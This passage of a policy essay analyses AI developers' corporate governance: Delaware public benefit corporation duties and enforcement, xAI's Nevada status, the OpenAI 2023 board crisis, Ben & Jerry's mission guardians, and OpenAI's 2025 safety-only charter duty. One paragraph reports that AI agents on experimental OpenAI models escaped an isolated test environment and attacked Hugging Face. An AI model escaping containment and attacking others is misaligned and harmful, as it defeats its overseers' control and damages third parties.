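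A company can require more than a simple majority to weaken its mission, but few do. Variant cites a 2024 study by Jens Dammann of all 19 PBCs then trading on American markets. Only four had such a rule, though thirteen of the other fifteen protected other parts of their charters that way. The rule also has to cover every way the mission could be weakened. The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, required a two-thirds vote to change its charter, but in 2024 the Court of Chancery let it move from Delaware to Nevada on a simple majority because the rule didn't mention moving to another state.

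### Permission to tell the truth in the minutes

The PBC form makes the most difference when a board wants to delay. The directors might record in their minutes that they chose the imaginary three-month delay for humanity's sake, knowing it would cost stockholders $5 billion. Those minutes would help a plaintiff suing the directors of an ordinary company. In a PBC they would help the directors instead, by showing that the board weighed stockholders' money against other people's safety, as section 365 requires.

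But a PBC board can just as easily release the model at once. The directors could record in the minutes that they read the safety staff's report, took the one-point reduction in risk seriously, and decided that the $5 billion mattered more. They could also record that the model would speed up medical research or keep the company ahead of less careful rivals. A public benefit as broad as Anthropic's supports release as well as delay, because a board can sincerely believe that humanity gains from having the model sooner.

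To win, a plaintiff would have to show that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that no sensible person could have agreed with their decision. The last is almost impossible to show, because other developers release models in similar circumstances, and a release that brings in revenue doesn't look like a waste of the company's assets.

The rule on stock ownership also makes a conflict hard to prove. If Anthropic's seven founders hold equal stakes, each is worth about $21 billion. The hypothetical delay would cost a director with that stake about $70 million, but the law could still treat the director's vote to release as disinterested if that were the only interest involved.

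Balancing therefore permits a costly safety measure but does not require one, and Anthropic's then general counsel told TIME much the same in 2024. OpenAI's charter contains a stricter clause for safety decisions, which the company had to add because the statute has nothing like it.

### The first ruling, in July 2026

For thirteen years no Delaware judge ruled on what PBC directors owe anyone. The first decision, the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), concerned MPower Financing, a student-loan company that was running out of cash in early 2025. Two of its existing lenders offered to rescue it with new money, which *Delaware Chancery* (2026), a post for company lawyers, puts at $20 million. In return, the lenders' holding would rise from about a quarter of the company to nearly 85%. A committee of independent directors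 hired advisers, looked for better offers and accepted the lenders' proposal.

Other stockholders sued, arguing that the committee was selling control of the company and so had to get them the best price, as Revlon's directors should have done. Greco and Guarnera (2026) explain in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* that the judge, Nathan Cook, held that the *Revlon* duty does not apply to a PBC, because directors cannot pursue only the highest price while also balancing it against other interests. He left open whether courts should examine such sales more closely than other decisions, by asking whether the directors' balance was within a reasonable range. He did not need to settle that because the plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was disinterested and had attacked only its search for better offers, so section 365 protected its members. Simmerman, Greecher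 and colleagues add in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that he read the phrase about "sound judgment" as ruling out only corporate waste, a very low bar for directors.

After the ruling, when an AI developer that is a PBC is being sold for cash, its board can choose $90 a share from a buyer who promises to keep the safety team over $100 from one who doesn't, as long as the board is informed and disinterested and does not simply give the company away. An ordinary company's board could not make that choice. The PBC's board is also free to accept the $100 offer and let the safety team go.

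The plaintiffs in the MPower case wanted more money, not more public benefit, and the public benefit helped to defeat them. Variant, writing shortly before the July ruling, claimed that in fifteen years no court had held a company to its stated benefit. The claim is well supported for Delaware, since Simmerman and colleagues describe the ruling as the first to address PBC directors' duties, and the directors won. The evidence is thinner for other states with such laws, though no contrary decision seems to have surfaced by December 2026. Variant counts Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI as one attempt, which failed in May 2026 when a jury found that he had sued too late. But Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, describes that suit as a complaint that OpenAI had abandoned its commitments as a non-profit, which is a different duty from the one in section 365.

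There may be few cases only because nobody with the right to sue has had much reason to, so the shortage doesn't show that companies are keeping to their missions.

### Who can enforce the balance

Section 367 limits suits over the balancing duty to plaintiffs who own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they sue. At a listed company worth more than $100 million, owning $2 million of stock is enough.

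Anthropic's listing therefore changed who could sue it. The Tech Portal valued the company at about $1.1 trillion at the offer price of $83 a share, counting only shares already outstanding. (The figure of $1.5 trillion also includes shares the company may still have to issue.) At the offer price, 2% of an unlisted Anthropic would have been worth about $22 billion. Once the company was listed, a stake of $2 million was enough, about 11,000 times smaller. That was 24,097 shares at the offer price, so 241 people with a hundred shares each could sue together. At the first day's close of $97.17, it was 20,583 shares.

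OpenAI is not listed, so the 2% rule still applies to it. According to Latsonas, Microsoft holds roughly 27% of the company and employees and other investors hold 47%, which leaves about 26% for the OpenAI Foundation, its non-profit parent. Variant valued the Foundation's stake at around $130 billion. On those figures, a 2% stake would be worth about $10 billion, so only the largest investors could sue without other shareholders joining them.

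At Anthropic the threshold is now low enough for a wealthy individual or a small campaign group to meet, but the plaintiff still has to be a stockholder. In a derivative suit, the plaintiff must normally have owned stock when the directors made the decision, so someone who buys shares because a release alarmed them is too late to challenge it that way.

Stockholders also have little reason to sue for more safety. An investor with $2 million in the imaginary developer would lose nearly $7,000 if the three-month delay went ahead, and would have to pay lawyers to force that delay. The same investor could instead sue the board for being too cautious, because stockholders' financial interests are among those the directors must balance. The directors would have the same protection in either case.

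Even a successful plaintiff might not change much. The Delaware Code does not bar courts from awarding money, although Variant claims that they can only order the company to change course. But if directors had no conflict of interest, failing to balance competing interests is not disloyalty, so the exculpation clause in most large companies' charters frees them from paying damages for it. A court could still issue an order, perhaps telling the directors to consider the public properly, but they could comply and still release the model.

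Public officials have no role under the statute either. Read literally, section 367 bars anyone who doesn't own the required shares from suing over the balance, and it makes no exception for Delaware's attorney general. Latsonas suggests that the attorney general could in principle sue if OpenAI strayed from its duty to humanity. That power seems to come from the state's supervision of charities, which reaches OpenAI through its non-profit parent, whereas Anthropic has no charity as its parent.

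### How these companies report and behave

Research on PBCs mostly covers what they put in writing. Variant cites two 2018 articles, by Ellen Berrey in a law journal and Caleb Diehl in a business magazine, for the finding that benefit corporations report inconsistently and often ignore the requirement to report. It also cites a 2024 review by Woodruff Sawyer, an insurance broker, to support a count that stockholders had sued only four of the listed Delaware PBCs, never over the balancing duty.

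The missions are often vague. Veeva, a software company and the first listed company to become a PBC, commits to making the industries it serves "more productive". Vital Farms, which sells eggs, lists six public benefits, including "bringing joy to our customers" and running a profitable business. It is hard to imagine what evidence would prove that either company had breached its mission.

None of this shows whether PBCs give up more profit for the public than ordinary companies do. A study would need to compare what the two kinds of company did when their mission cost them money, and Dammann's 19 listed companies would be a small sample for that. Greg Curtis, who runs the non-profit that owns most of the clothing company Patagonia, told Latsonas that the form can slip into "greenwashing completely". He worries that a board with several aims can always name the one that suits its decision,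 which is also the standard argument for making directors answer to stockholders alone.

PBC law is also limited because it binds the company but does not stop its staff from leaving. Inflection, an AI developer, was a PBC with a mission of improving "human well-being and productivity". In 2024, as Variant recounts, Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff. Inflection kept its legal form and its mission, but the people who had been building its models now worked for an ordinary corporation.

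### Nevada's stricter law, and how xAI left it

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. Its registered purpose was to advance scientific discovery and deepen understanding of the universe. On paper, the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* placed more demanding rules on xAI than Delaware's statute places on OpenAI and Anthropic.

| | Delaware | Nevada |
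|---|---|---|
| Directors' task | Balance three interests | Consider effects on shareholders, staff, customers, the community, the environment and the company's own aims |
| Purpose | One or more specific benefits | A general benefit to society and the environment, plus any specific ones |
| Report | To stockholders, at least every two years | To shareholders every year, and on the company's website |
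| Measure of progress | The board's own standards | A standard developed by an independent body |
| Who can sue | Holders of 2% of the shares, or of $2 million in a listed company if that is less | The company, any director, holders of 2% of a class of shares, owners of 5% of a parent company, or anyone the company's articles or bylaws authorise |
| Vote to drop the status | A majority of the voting shares | Two-thirds of every class, including classes that normally have no vote |

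The most useful difference between Nevada's law and Delaware's is who can sue. In Nevada, a single director who lost the vote on the three-month delay could sue without owning any stock. A Nevada company could also give that right to an outsider, such as a university laboratory that tests models for dangerous capabilities. Under Delaware's section 367, the laboratory would have to buy stock first.

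Nevada's law is still mostly permissive. Directors must consider the public but don't have to give it priority, unless the company has stated that it will put a specific benefit first. Neither directors nor the company pay damages for failing to create the benefit, though a court can make a defendant who broke the rules without justification cover the plaintiff's costs. Some accounts overstate the law's strength. The statute lets a company assess itself against an outside standard, without an audit, although The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported that an outsider would have to assess xAI each year. The statute's list of who can sue does not include the attorney general, although the Future of Life Institute reported that it did.

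According to Variant, xAI had dropped its benefit status by May 2024 without ever publishing a benefit report. It may have missed only one, since the first report would have been due at the end of April for a company whose financial year ended in December 2023. The statute requires two-thirds of every class of shares to approve ending the status, a higher threshold than the vote that elects the board, which Variant says is enough. But this gives little protection if the founder and a small group of friendly investors hold the shares.

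Few outsiders noticed that xAI had stopped being a benefit corporation. The Future of Life Institute, which monitors AI companies closely, still listed it as one in July 2025. In May 2026, after SpaceX had taken xAI over, Musk was dissolving it as a separate company, according to Mint's *Elon Musk is dissolving his AI company. What that means*.

### Missions a court could check

Variant proposes that developers replace vague missions with ones a judge could test against the facts. A charter might forbid the company to release its most advanced models until they had undergone a specified safety evaluation, or rule out products with listed capabilities. A court would then have to decide whether the evaluation took place before the release, which is much easier than deciding whether the directors struck a reasonable balance.

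The drafting would need more care than Variant's examples suggest. If the evaluation were only the company's stated public benefit, it would be one of three interests to balance. The directors could skip it, record that the money mattered more and rely on section 365 to protect them. To bind them, the charter would have to make the evaluation a limit on the company's powers, so that they could not authorise a release without it, however they balanced the interests. The court in McRitchie's case against Meta noted that anything directors do outside such a limit is void. A stockholder with a single share could arguably ask a judge to stop the release, because section 367's minimum shareholding applies only to suits over the balance.

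The charter would also have to set a passing mark. A company obliged only to run the test could get an alarming result and still release the model. In the imaginary case, the safety staff want three months of repairs as well as tests, and a duty only to test would not guarantee the repairs.

The main objection to putting a safety test in the charter is that tests go out of date. A test that separates safe models from dangerous ones this year may miss next year's dangers, or block a harmless model because it measures something that no longer matters. Changing the test would mean amending the charter, which takes a board proposal and a stockholder vote. If the charter let the board update the test without a stockholder vote, the change would be quick, but a board in a hurry to release a model could choose an easier test.

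A better version of the charter would name an independent evaluator instead of a test, and forbid the release of a model until it had passed the evaluator's current test. That would keep the test up to date, but it would also let an outside body veto the company's most valuable products. The company would have to settle who pays the evaluator, how quickly it must answer, and what happens if it closes or a rival buys it. Investors would want answers before they put in money, and they might also want a way around the veto.

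Fan and Nguyen, two American law professors, would instead amend corporate law so that AI start-ups must have a board safety committee. Such a rule wouldn't depend on a founder's goodwill, and it would make it harder for directors to claim they never heard the safety staff's warnings. But a committee that was only required to hear those warnings could still advise the board to release a model.

Variant, which invests in start-ups, concedes that every control beyond investors' reach makes a company harder to finance. It advises founders to include the charter provision at incorporation, when they give up the least, and to schedule stronger controls for later. A developer that already has outside investors would have to amend its charter to add the same provision, and its stockholders would have to vote for a limit that could cost them billions.

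## When mission guardians confronted investors: OpenAI in 2023 and Ben & Jerry's

Investors who dislike the idea of an outside veto can point to precedents. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, looked for companies that take investors' money but let a self-appointed body override those investors for a mission sharply at odds with profit. They found three: the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. At the first two, these mission guardians fought the investors in public and lost.

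### What OpenAI's directors controlled

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations, with directors who chose their own successors. Donations could not pay for the research it planned, so in 2019 the directors moved the business and its staff into a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, later committed up to $13 billion, and held 49% of the subsidiary. The non-profit's directors still had full control of the subsidiary. They could dismiss the chief executive or hold back a model, and the investors could not vote them out.

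OpenAI had warned its investors that its mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and that they would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". It also capped their profits, but at up to a hundred times the investment, which does little to weaken anyone's interest in profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, calculates that Microsoft could have made $1.3 trillion before reaching its cap.

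### November 2023, day by day

On Friday 17 November the non-profit had six directors. Three worked for OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation. At noon everyone except Brockman joined a video call, where Altman learned that he had been removed as chief executive and director. Microsoft had a few minutes' notice. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no example. It made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned.

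By Saturday, Microsoft, the investment firm Thrive Capital and other investors were pressing for Altman's return, and OpenAI's senior managers were negotiating with the board. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One of them replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. That was probably an accurate statement of the directors' legal position.

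On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Hours later Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join the company with colleagues to lead a new AI research team.

On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it. Sutskever had helped to remove Altman three days earlier and now said publicly that he regretted it.

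On Wednesday 22 November the board gave in and brought Altman back as chief executive. Every director except D'Angelo agreed to step down, and the company named two new directors to serve with him. Microsoft soon gained the right to send an observer to board meetings, and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

The directors gave fuller reasons only later. Toner said in December 2023 that they had wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. It emerged that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. Reporters also described a clash between Altman and Toner over a research paper in which she had criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. In 2026, former directors testified at the trial of Elon Musk's unsuccessful suit against OpenAI that Altman had misled them, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*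 (Gioino, 2026). These reasons bear on safety, because directors need to be able to trust the chief executive's reports to know whether a model is safe. But none of them concerns an attempt by the board to stop a particular dangerous model.

### How investors won without a vote

Microsoft's most effective means of pressure was its offer to hire OpenAI's employees. If OpenAI had collapsed, Thrive and the other financial investors would have lost nearly everything, so they could only plead. Microsoft would have lost its stake too, but it would have gained most of the people who made the stake valuable, so it was believable that Microsoft would let the company fail.

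The employees had financial reasons to pressure the board. They held equity in a company that TIME valued at more than $80 billion, and they were waiting for a share sale, led by Thrive, where they could cash out some of it. A collapse would have prevented that sale, while Microsoft's offer let them threaten to leave without risking their salaries.

OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for much of its money and computing, so a board that defied Microsoft would have had to find both elsewhere, without most of the company's researchers.

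None of this gave anyone a legal right to remove the directors, who could have refused to go. They would then have governed a company of about 70 people while the other 700 carried on the same work at Microsoft, an ordinary corporation with no mission guardian. (Most of Inflection's staff did move to Microsoft a few months later.) The directors had the power to destroy OpenAI, but doing so would not have made AI any safer unless the staff had also stopped working on AI.

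### Ben & Jerry's independent board

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made it known for progressive causes as well as ice cream. By 1999 its shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, and in 2000 the consumer-goods group Unilever bought it. To win the deal, Unilever agreed to leave the social mission to an independent board. Nine of the board's eleven seats went to directors who chose their colleagues and successors, and Unilever appointed the other two.

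Fried and Reiter use the merger documents to describe how Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever divided their powers. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's historical social mission and for protecting the brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing or using the trademark in a way that most directors reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity. Unilever appointed the chief executive and kept control of finance and operations. Unlike OpenAI's directors, the board therefore had no control over the company's money or staff.

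For two decades Unilever and the board settled their disagreements in private. When the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, the board objected that this would betray the social mission. By the board's account, Unilever kept the factory open. If that is right, a mission guardian made an owner give up a saving with little notice outside the company.

### The dispute over sales in occupied territory

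Since the late 1980s an Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, had held a licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel and in the territories it controls beyond its 1967 borders. Around 2014, activists began pressing the board to end sales in those territories. Anuradha Mittal, who ran a campaigning non-profit, became the board's chair in 2018, and in July 2020 the board told managers to plan to end sales in Israeli settlements.

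On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in occupied Palestinian territory and would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, Unilever's appointee, also promised that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position. The promise would have been hard to keep, because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers based on location.

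The announcement led to boycotts of Unilever, criticism from American senators and several lawsuits. At least half a dozen states, including New York, ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's fund held $111 million of Unilever shares.

The total cost to Unilever's investors is much less certain. Fried and Reiter report a fall of almost $10 billion in its market value over a very short period, while Gioino gives $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever had just published disappointing results and warned about rising commodity costs, and neither figure separates the effects of that news from the boycott's. Fried and Reiter also mention that Unilever's chief executive later resigned, but a Reuters headline in their footnotes links his exit to a "GSK debacle" and the arrival of an activist investor.

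In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the Hebrew version of the brand, the right to register an Arabic one, and everything else he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely. The board sued Unilever the following month, arguing that the company had no right to hand over a brand entrusted to the board.

That case ended in December 2022 with a confidential settlement, parts of which later became public. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million over two years to human-rights and humanitarian groups chosen by Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent, and to buy ingredients from Palestinian almond growers. In 2023 the parties fixed the almond payments at $2 million a year for at least ten years. Unilever rejected Mittal's first choice of charities, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever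 of blocking donations and suppressing social-media posts about Israel. Unilever denied the accusations.

By the end of 2025 Unilever had moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two company appointees. Magnum said it would pick a new independent chair, who would choose the other independent directors. In early 2026 the former directors asked the court to let them challenge the bylaw changes, and in May Fried and Reiter described the 2024 suit as still under way.

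If the changes stand, the owner will have used new rules on who could serve to remove guardians it supposedly could not remove. Anyone drafting a similar arrangement would need to prevent the owner from changing either the guardians' powers or their terms of office.

### Guardians who answer to nobody

Critics usually say that mission guardians will do too little because investors, founders and staff will wear them down. Fried and Reiter accept this but argue that guardians may also do too much. A company can reward managers for profit, but it cannot measure benefit to humanity well enough to reward guardians for it. And no one can replace guardians who appoint themselves. Fried and Reiter call such people "agents without principals", who may pursue a private cause or misjudge a situation while others bear the consequences.

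They use "Ben & Jerry's risk" to mean the danger that guardians will harm investors and also set back their own mission, and they believe this happened in both cases. Zinger, whose licence was about to expire, ended up with permanent rights. At OpenAI, Altman stayed and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Sutskever and Murati, whom press reports placed among the more safety-minded staff, later founded competing companies. TIME reported that Jan Leike, one of OpenAI's safety leaders, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

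Fried and Reiter's remedy is a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of stockholders remove the guardians. Anthropic's stockholders had this power when Fried and Reiter wrote. Guardians could still push the company towards its mission, but they would avoid anything that nearly all investors would oppose. Fried and Reiter concede that this would also weaken the guardians' protection of the public. They don't claim to know whether society is better off with guardians whom investors cannot remove, but they predict that few companies will choose to have them. They also warn regulators that guardians at one or two developers would achieve little, because rivals would take up whatever those developers gave up.

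The claim that guardians set back their own mission is weaker than the claim that they failed. If OpenAI's directors had done nothing, Altman would still have been chief executive. Zinger would probably still have been selling ice cream if the board had let his licence continue. What the guardians lost by acting was mainly their own seats, along with some colleagues at OpenAI. Ben & Jerry's board also won promises of $5 million in donations and at least $20 million for almond growers, which Fried and Reiter count as an abuse of its bargaining power but which its members presumably saw as progress. (Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes they discuss.)

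*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), an article in the Washington University Law Review, argues instead that the danger at Ben & Jerry's was an unchecked parent company whose motives differed from its subsidiary's, and that the law should protect such subsidiaries more. The facts support part of this. The board had formal authority over the brand, but Unilever ran the company, appointed its chief executive and transferred the Israeli rights before the board got to court.

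A kill switch would not have helped OpenAI's mission in 2023 either. Investors would have voted the directors out instead of forcing them out, which would have damaged the company less but left the same people in charge. Fried and Reiter expect investors to leave the guardians alone when humanity is at risk, partly because investors would fear public criticism or government intervention. That may be true in an obvious emergency, but the imaginary three-month delay would cost investors more than it saved them, and they could honestly think the reduction in risk too small to justify it. Investors would then have a financial reason to remove a guardian in the case where one would be most useful.

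### Amoral drift

Other research predicts that guardians will give way. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to lose their social commitments over time, even when many shareholders support them. In their account, this happens through takeover bids. Suppose a shareholder would give up $1,000 to stop a company polluting a river, and a bidder who intends to pollute offers her $200 more than her shares are worth. She would refuse if her decision alone settled the outcome. But if there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it does, refusing is worth about $1 to her, so she sells, and other shareholders reason the same way. A board that expects such a bid may start polluting first, so that no bidder can promise higher profits.

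Hart and Zingales suggested protecting the mission by taking power away from shareholders, through charter provisions, shares with unequal votes or a board like a charitable foundation's. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic did this but left their missions exposed to a larger threat from employees and suppliers. AI developers depend unusually heavily on scarce researchers and on computing from large technology companies, and they give both groups a share of future profits. *Amoral Drift* calls these employees and suppliers "superstakeholders". They have a shareholder's interest in profit, and they can also stop the company from functioning, which most shareholders can't.

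Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, was the first to apply the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, in December 2023. He argued that they need so much cash that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". In earlier work with Lucian Bebchuk, he had attributed directors' loyalty to investors in ordinary companies to the fact that investors appoint them and that their pay often depends on the share price. Neither was true of OpenAI's non-profit board, but the company still needed cash.

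Tallarita also doubts that enforcement from outside will work well. State attorneys general are supposed to hold non-profit directors to their duties, but he wrote in 2024 that they are usually too busy and short of staff to do it well. In a November 2026 podcast, *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10* (Frazier, 2026), he and Frazier discussed Anthropic's arrangements and what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts starkly with profit.

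Tallarita and the Harvard Law Review chapter explain the events of November 2023 better than Fried and Reiter do. The guardians did act boldly, but a supplier and a workforce with large stakes in the company's success stopped them. A kill switch, which takes power from guardians, would not reduce that pressure.

### Bad design or bad preparation?

OpenAI's directors made mistakes that a different board could have avoided. They gave their most important partner a few minutes' notice, and they gave their staff no example of what Altman had done. Within three days, their interim chief executive and one of the directors had joined the campaign against them. A board with evidence ready to show and a successor committed to staying might have kept enough staff to survive.

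Two of the directors, Toner and McCauley, drew a more pessimistic lesson. They wrote in 2024 that without outside oversight, self-regulation by AI companies "will end up unenforceable, especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives", and that governments must play an active role. They are hardly neutral about why their own decision failed, but they saw that pressure first-hand.

Neither episode involved a costly safety measure. Staff who refuse to lose a popular chief executive might still accept a delay. An employee with $2 million of stock in the imaginary developer would lose about $27,000 from the three-month delay, even if it saved investors nothing. Few people would move to a competitor over $27,000, especially if colleagues they trusted had explained why the model needed more work. OpenAI's employees stood to lose most of their equity's value in November 2023.

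Two cases are also too few to give a failure rate, and one of them involved an ice cream company and a territorial conflict rather than AI safety. The sample is biased too, because public fights attract lawyers and reporters, while a guardian who quietly persuades an owner to keep a factory open leaves little record. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians might work well for a long time, or even indefinitely. They also think OpenAI's present directors are unlikely to repeat 2023 soon, though they worry about successors nobody can yet predict.

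### Companies that foundations control

Foundations and trusts have controlled large companies for decades. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the shareholder-elected directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, and a trust that supports a school holds roughly 80% of the votes in the American chocolate company Hershey. Such companies are more common in Europe than in the United States. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, the limited research on these companies finds that they are relatively profitable and suggests that foundation ownership can restrain short-term profit-seeking or preserve a mission.

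The research also suggests that they do better when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the company's managers. OpenAI did not meet that condition in 2023, when three of the non-profit's six directors, including the chief executive, worked for the company they were supposed to oversee.

But Fried and Reiter explain why these companies provide little evidence about overriding investors. Hershey's trust needs the company's profits to pay for its school, and Novo Nordisk's foundation needs dividends to fund medical research and humanitarian work, so both gain when other stockholders gain. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia also have owners with a mission, but no outside investors to override. A foundation like Novo Nordisk's might well support a delay that made the company more valuable in ten years, but its record doesn't show that it would accept one that never earned back the lost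 profits.

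## OpenAI since 2025: a safety-only duty in the charter

Like those foundations, OpenAI's non-profit parent now gains when other investors do, because it owns about a quarter of the company. But OpenAI has also promised two American states that investors' returns will not count in decisions about safety and security. On these issues, its charter requires directors to consider only the company's mission.

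OpenAI's original plan, from December 2024, was much weaker. A PBC would have run the whole business, beside a separate charity working on health care, education and science. The charity would have had no more power over the company than any other minority stockholder. OpenAI changed the plan in May 2025, after pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They could intervene because OpenAI was a Delaware charity with assets in California. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's charities, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Both states let a revised plan go ahead on 28 October 2025.

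### The Foundation and its Class N shares

The OpenAI Foundation, the renamed non-profit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business. Investors' profits are no longer capped. In exchange, the Foundation received 26% of the company and a warrant, which OpenAI's *Our structure* describes as a right to "significant additional equity" if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of campaigners that opposed the restructuring, estimates that new investment may since have reduced the stake to about 22%, worth roughly $190 billion.

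The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint directors and the right to remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell material assets or issue more Class N shares. It also needs approval to create other shares that carry votes in director elections, with an exception for acquisitions.

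Investors cannot appoint directors, but they can remove a few. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which cites the charter, a two-thirds vote of stockholders can remove a director, but stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The company had nine directors in September 2026, so investors could have removed three in a year, and the Foundation would have chosen the replacements. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation holds 22% of them, the other stockholders would need about 86% of the remaining votes to remove a director, which they could hardly reach without Microsoft, the largest of them.

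These powers last only as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, and its own board can decide to give them up.

### What OpenAI promised the two states

OpenAI made its promises to California in a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), Rob Bonta. His counterpart in Delaware, Kathy Jennings, obtained nearly identical commitments before issuing a Statement of No Objection. The terms that matter most for safety are these:

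| Subject | OpenAI's promise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions | The company's directors consider only the mission, not stockholders' money or any other interest | What counts as a safety or security issue |
| Safety and Security Committee | It belongs to the Foundation, can require safeguards or halt a release, and has a contractual right of approval | The exact scope of that right, which is in unpublished documents |
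| Committee chair | The chair sits only on the Foundation's board and observes the company's board meetings | Whether other members sit on both boards |
| Separate directors | Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the chair, are not on the company's board | Whether all the others sit on both |
| Independence | Most of the company's directors are independent | Which outside interests count, since the company's board decides |
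| Resources | The company gives the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge | How much goes to overseeing safety |
| Reports | The company publishes a report on its mission at least once a year, and its senior managers meet California's officials quarterly | Whether it must report a particular dangerous test result |
| Notice | The Foundation warns the states 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | Whether the states can refuse, since they receive only notice |

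OpenAI must also give California 21 days' notice if it plans to move its headquarters out of the state, and advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The notice gives officials time to go to court, and they can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal.

If OpenAI breaches the memorandum, California can sue it in San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum sets no fine, so the state would have to ask a judge to order OpenAI to keep its promises, or use its general powers over charities. Not For Private Gain argues that those powers are broad enough for either state to act if the Foundation kept a company director who was undermining the mission, or if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

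Jennings spent more than a year on her review and hired a New York law firm and the investment bank Moelis to help, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*. This makes it harder to apply Roberto Tallarita's doubt that attorneys general have the time and staff to supervise a charity well. But Jennings's spokesperson told the newspaper that such intervention "does not happen often", and approving one transaction is a much smaller job than supervising an AI developer's safety decisions for years.

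### Who decides that an issue is about safety?

A proposal to delay a model because it failed a dangerous-capability test is clearly a safety issue. Other decisions are harder to classify, such as how much computing power to devote to safety research, whether to sign a contract with the Pentagon, or whether to lobby against a safety law. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, which might show which decisions OpenAI counts as safety issues.

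The committee can settle some of these cases by taking them up, because everything its members do in that role falls under the safety-only rule. But it has to hear about them first. If the company's board treats a decision as commercial and nobody tells the committee, the directors apply the ordinary PBC balance, which takes investors' financial interests into account. The memorandum doesn't require an outsider to check how the board classified the decision.

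The rule also binds only directors, while employees make most safety decisions. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped an isolated testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping the test "was not required". Nothing public suggests that any director took part in the decision. Directors can set rules for their staff, but an engineer who considers a deadline when deciding whether to keep a test running does not breach the charter.

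### Does "only the mission" require a delay?

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI systems generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. Suppose its board faces the imaginary three-month delay, which would prevent $50 billion of expected harm to the world and cost investors $20 billion. The directors are not allowed to count the investors' $20 billion, so they have to compare the $50 billion with what humanity would lose by waiting.

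They might still release the model. If they honestly believe that patients, scientists and other users would gain $60 billion from having it three months sooner, the mission favours release. They might also believe that a less careful developer would take the lead if they waited. OpenAI's leaders have long had such reasons. Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that the safer future is "one where power is broadly distributed" (quoted in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

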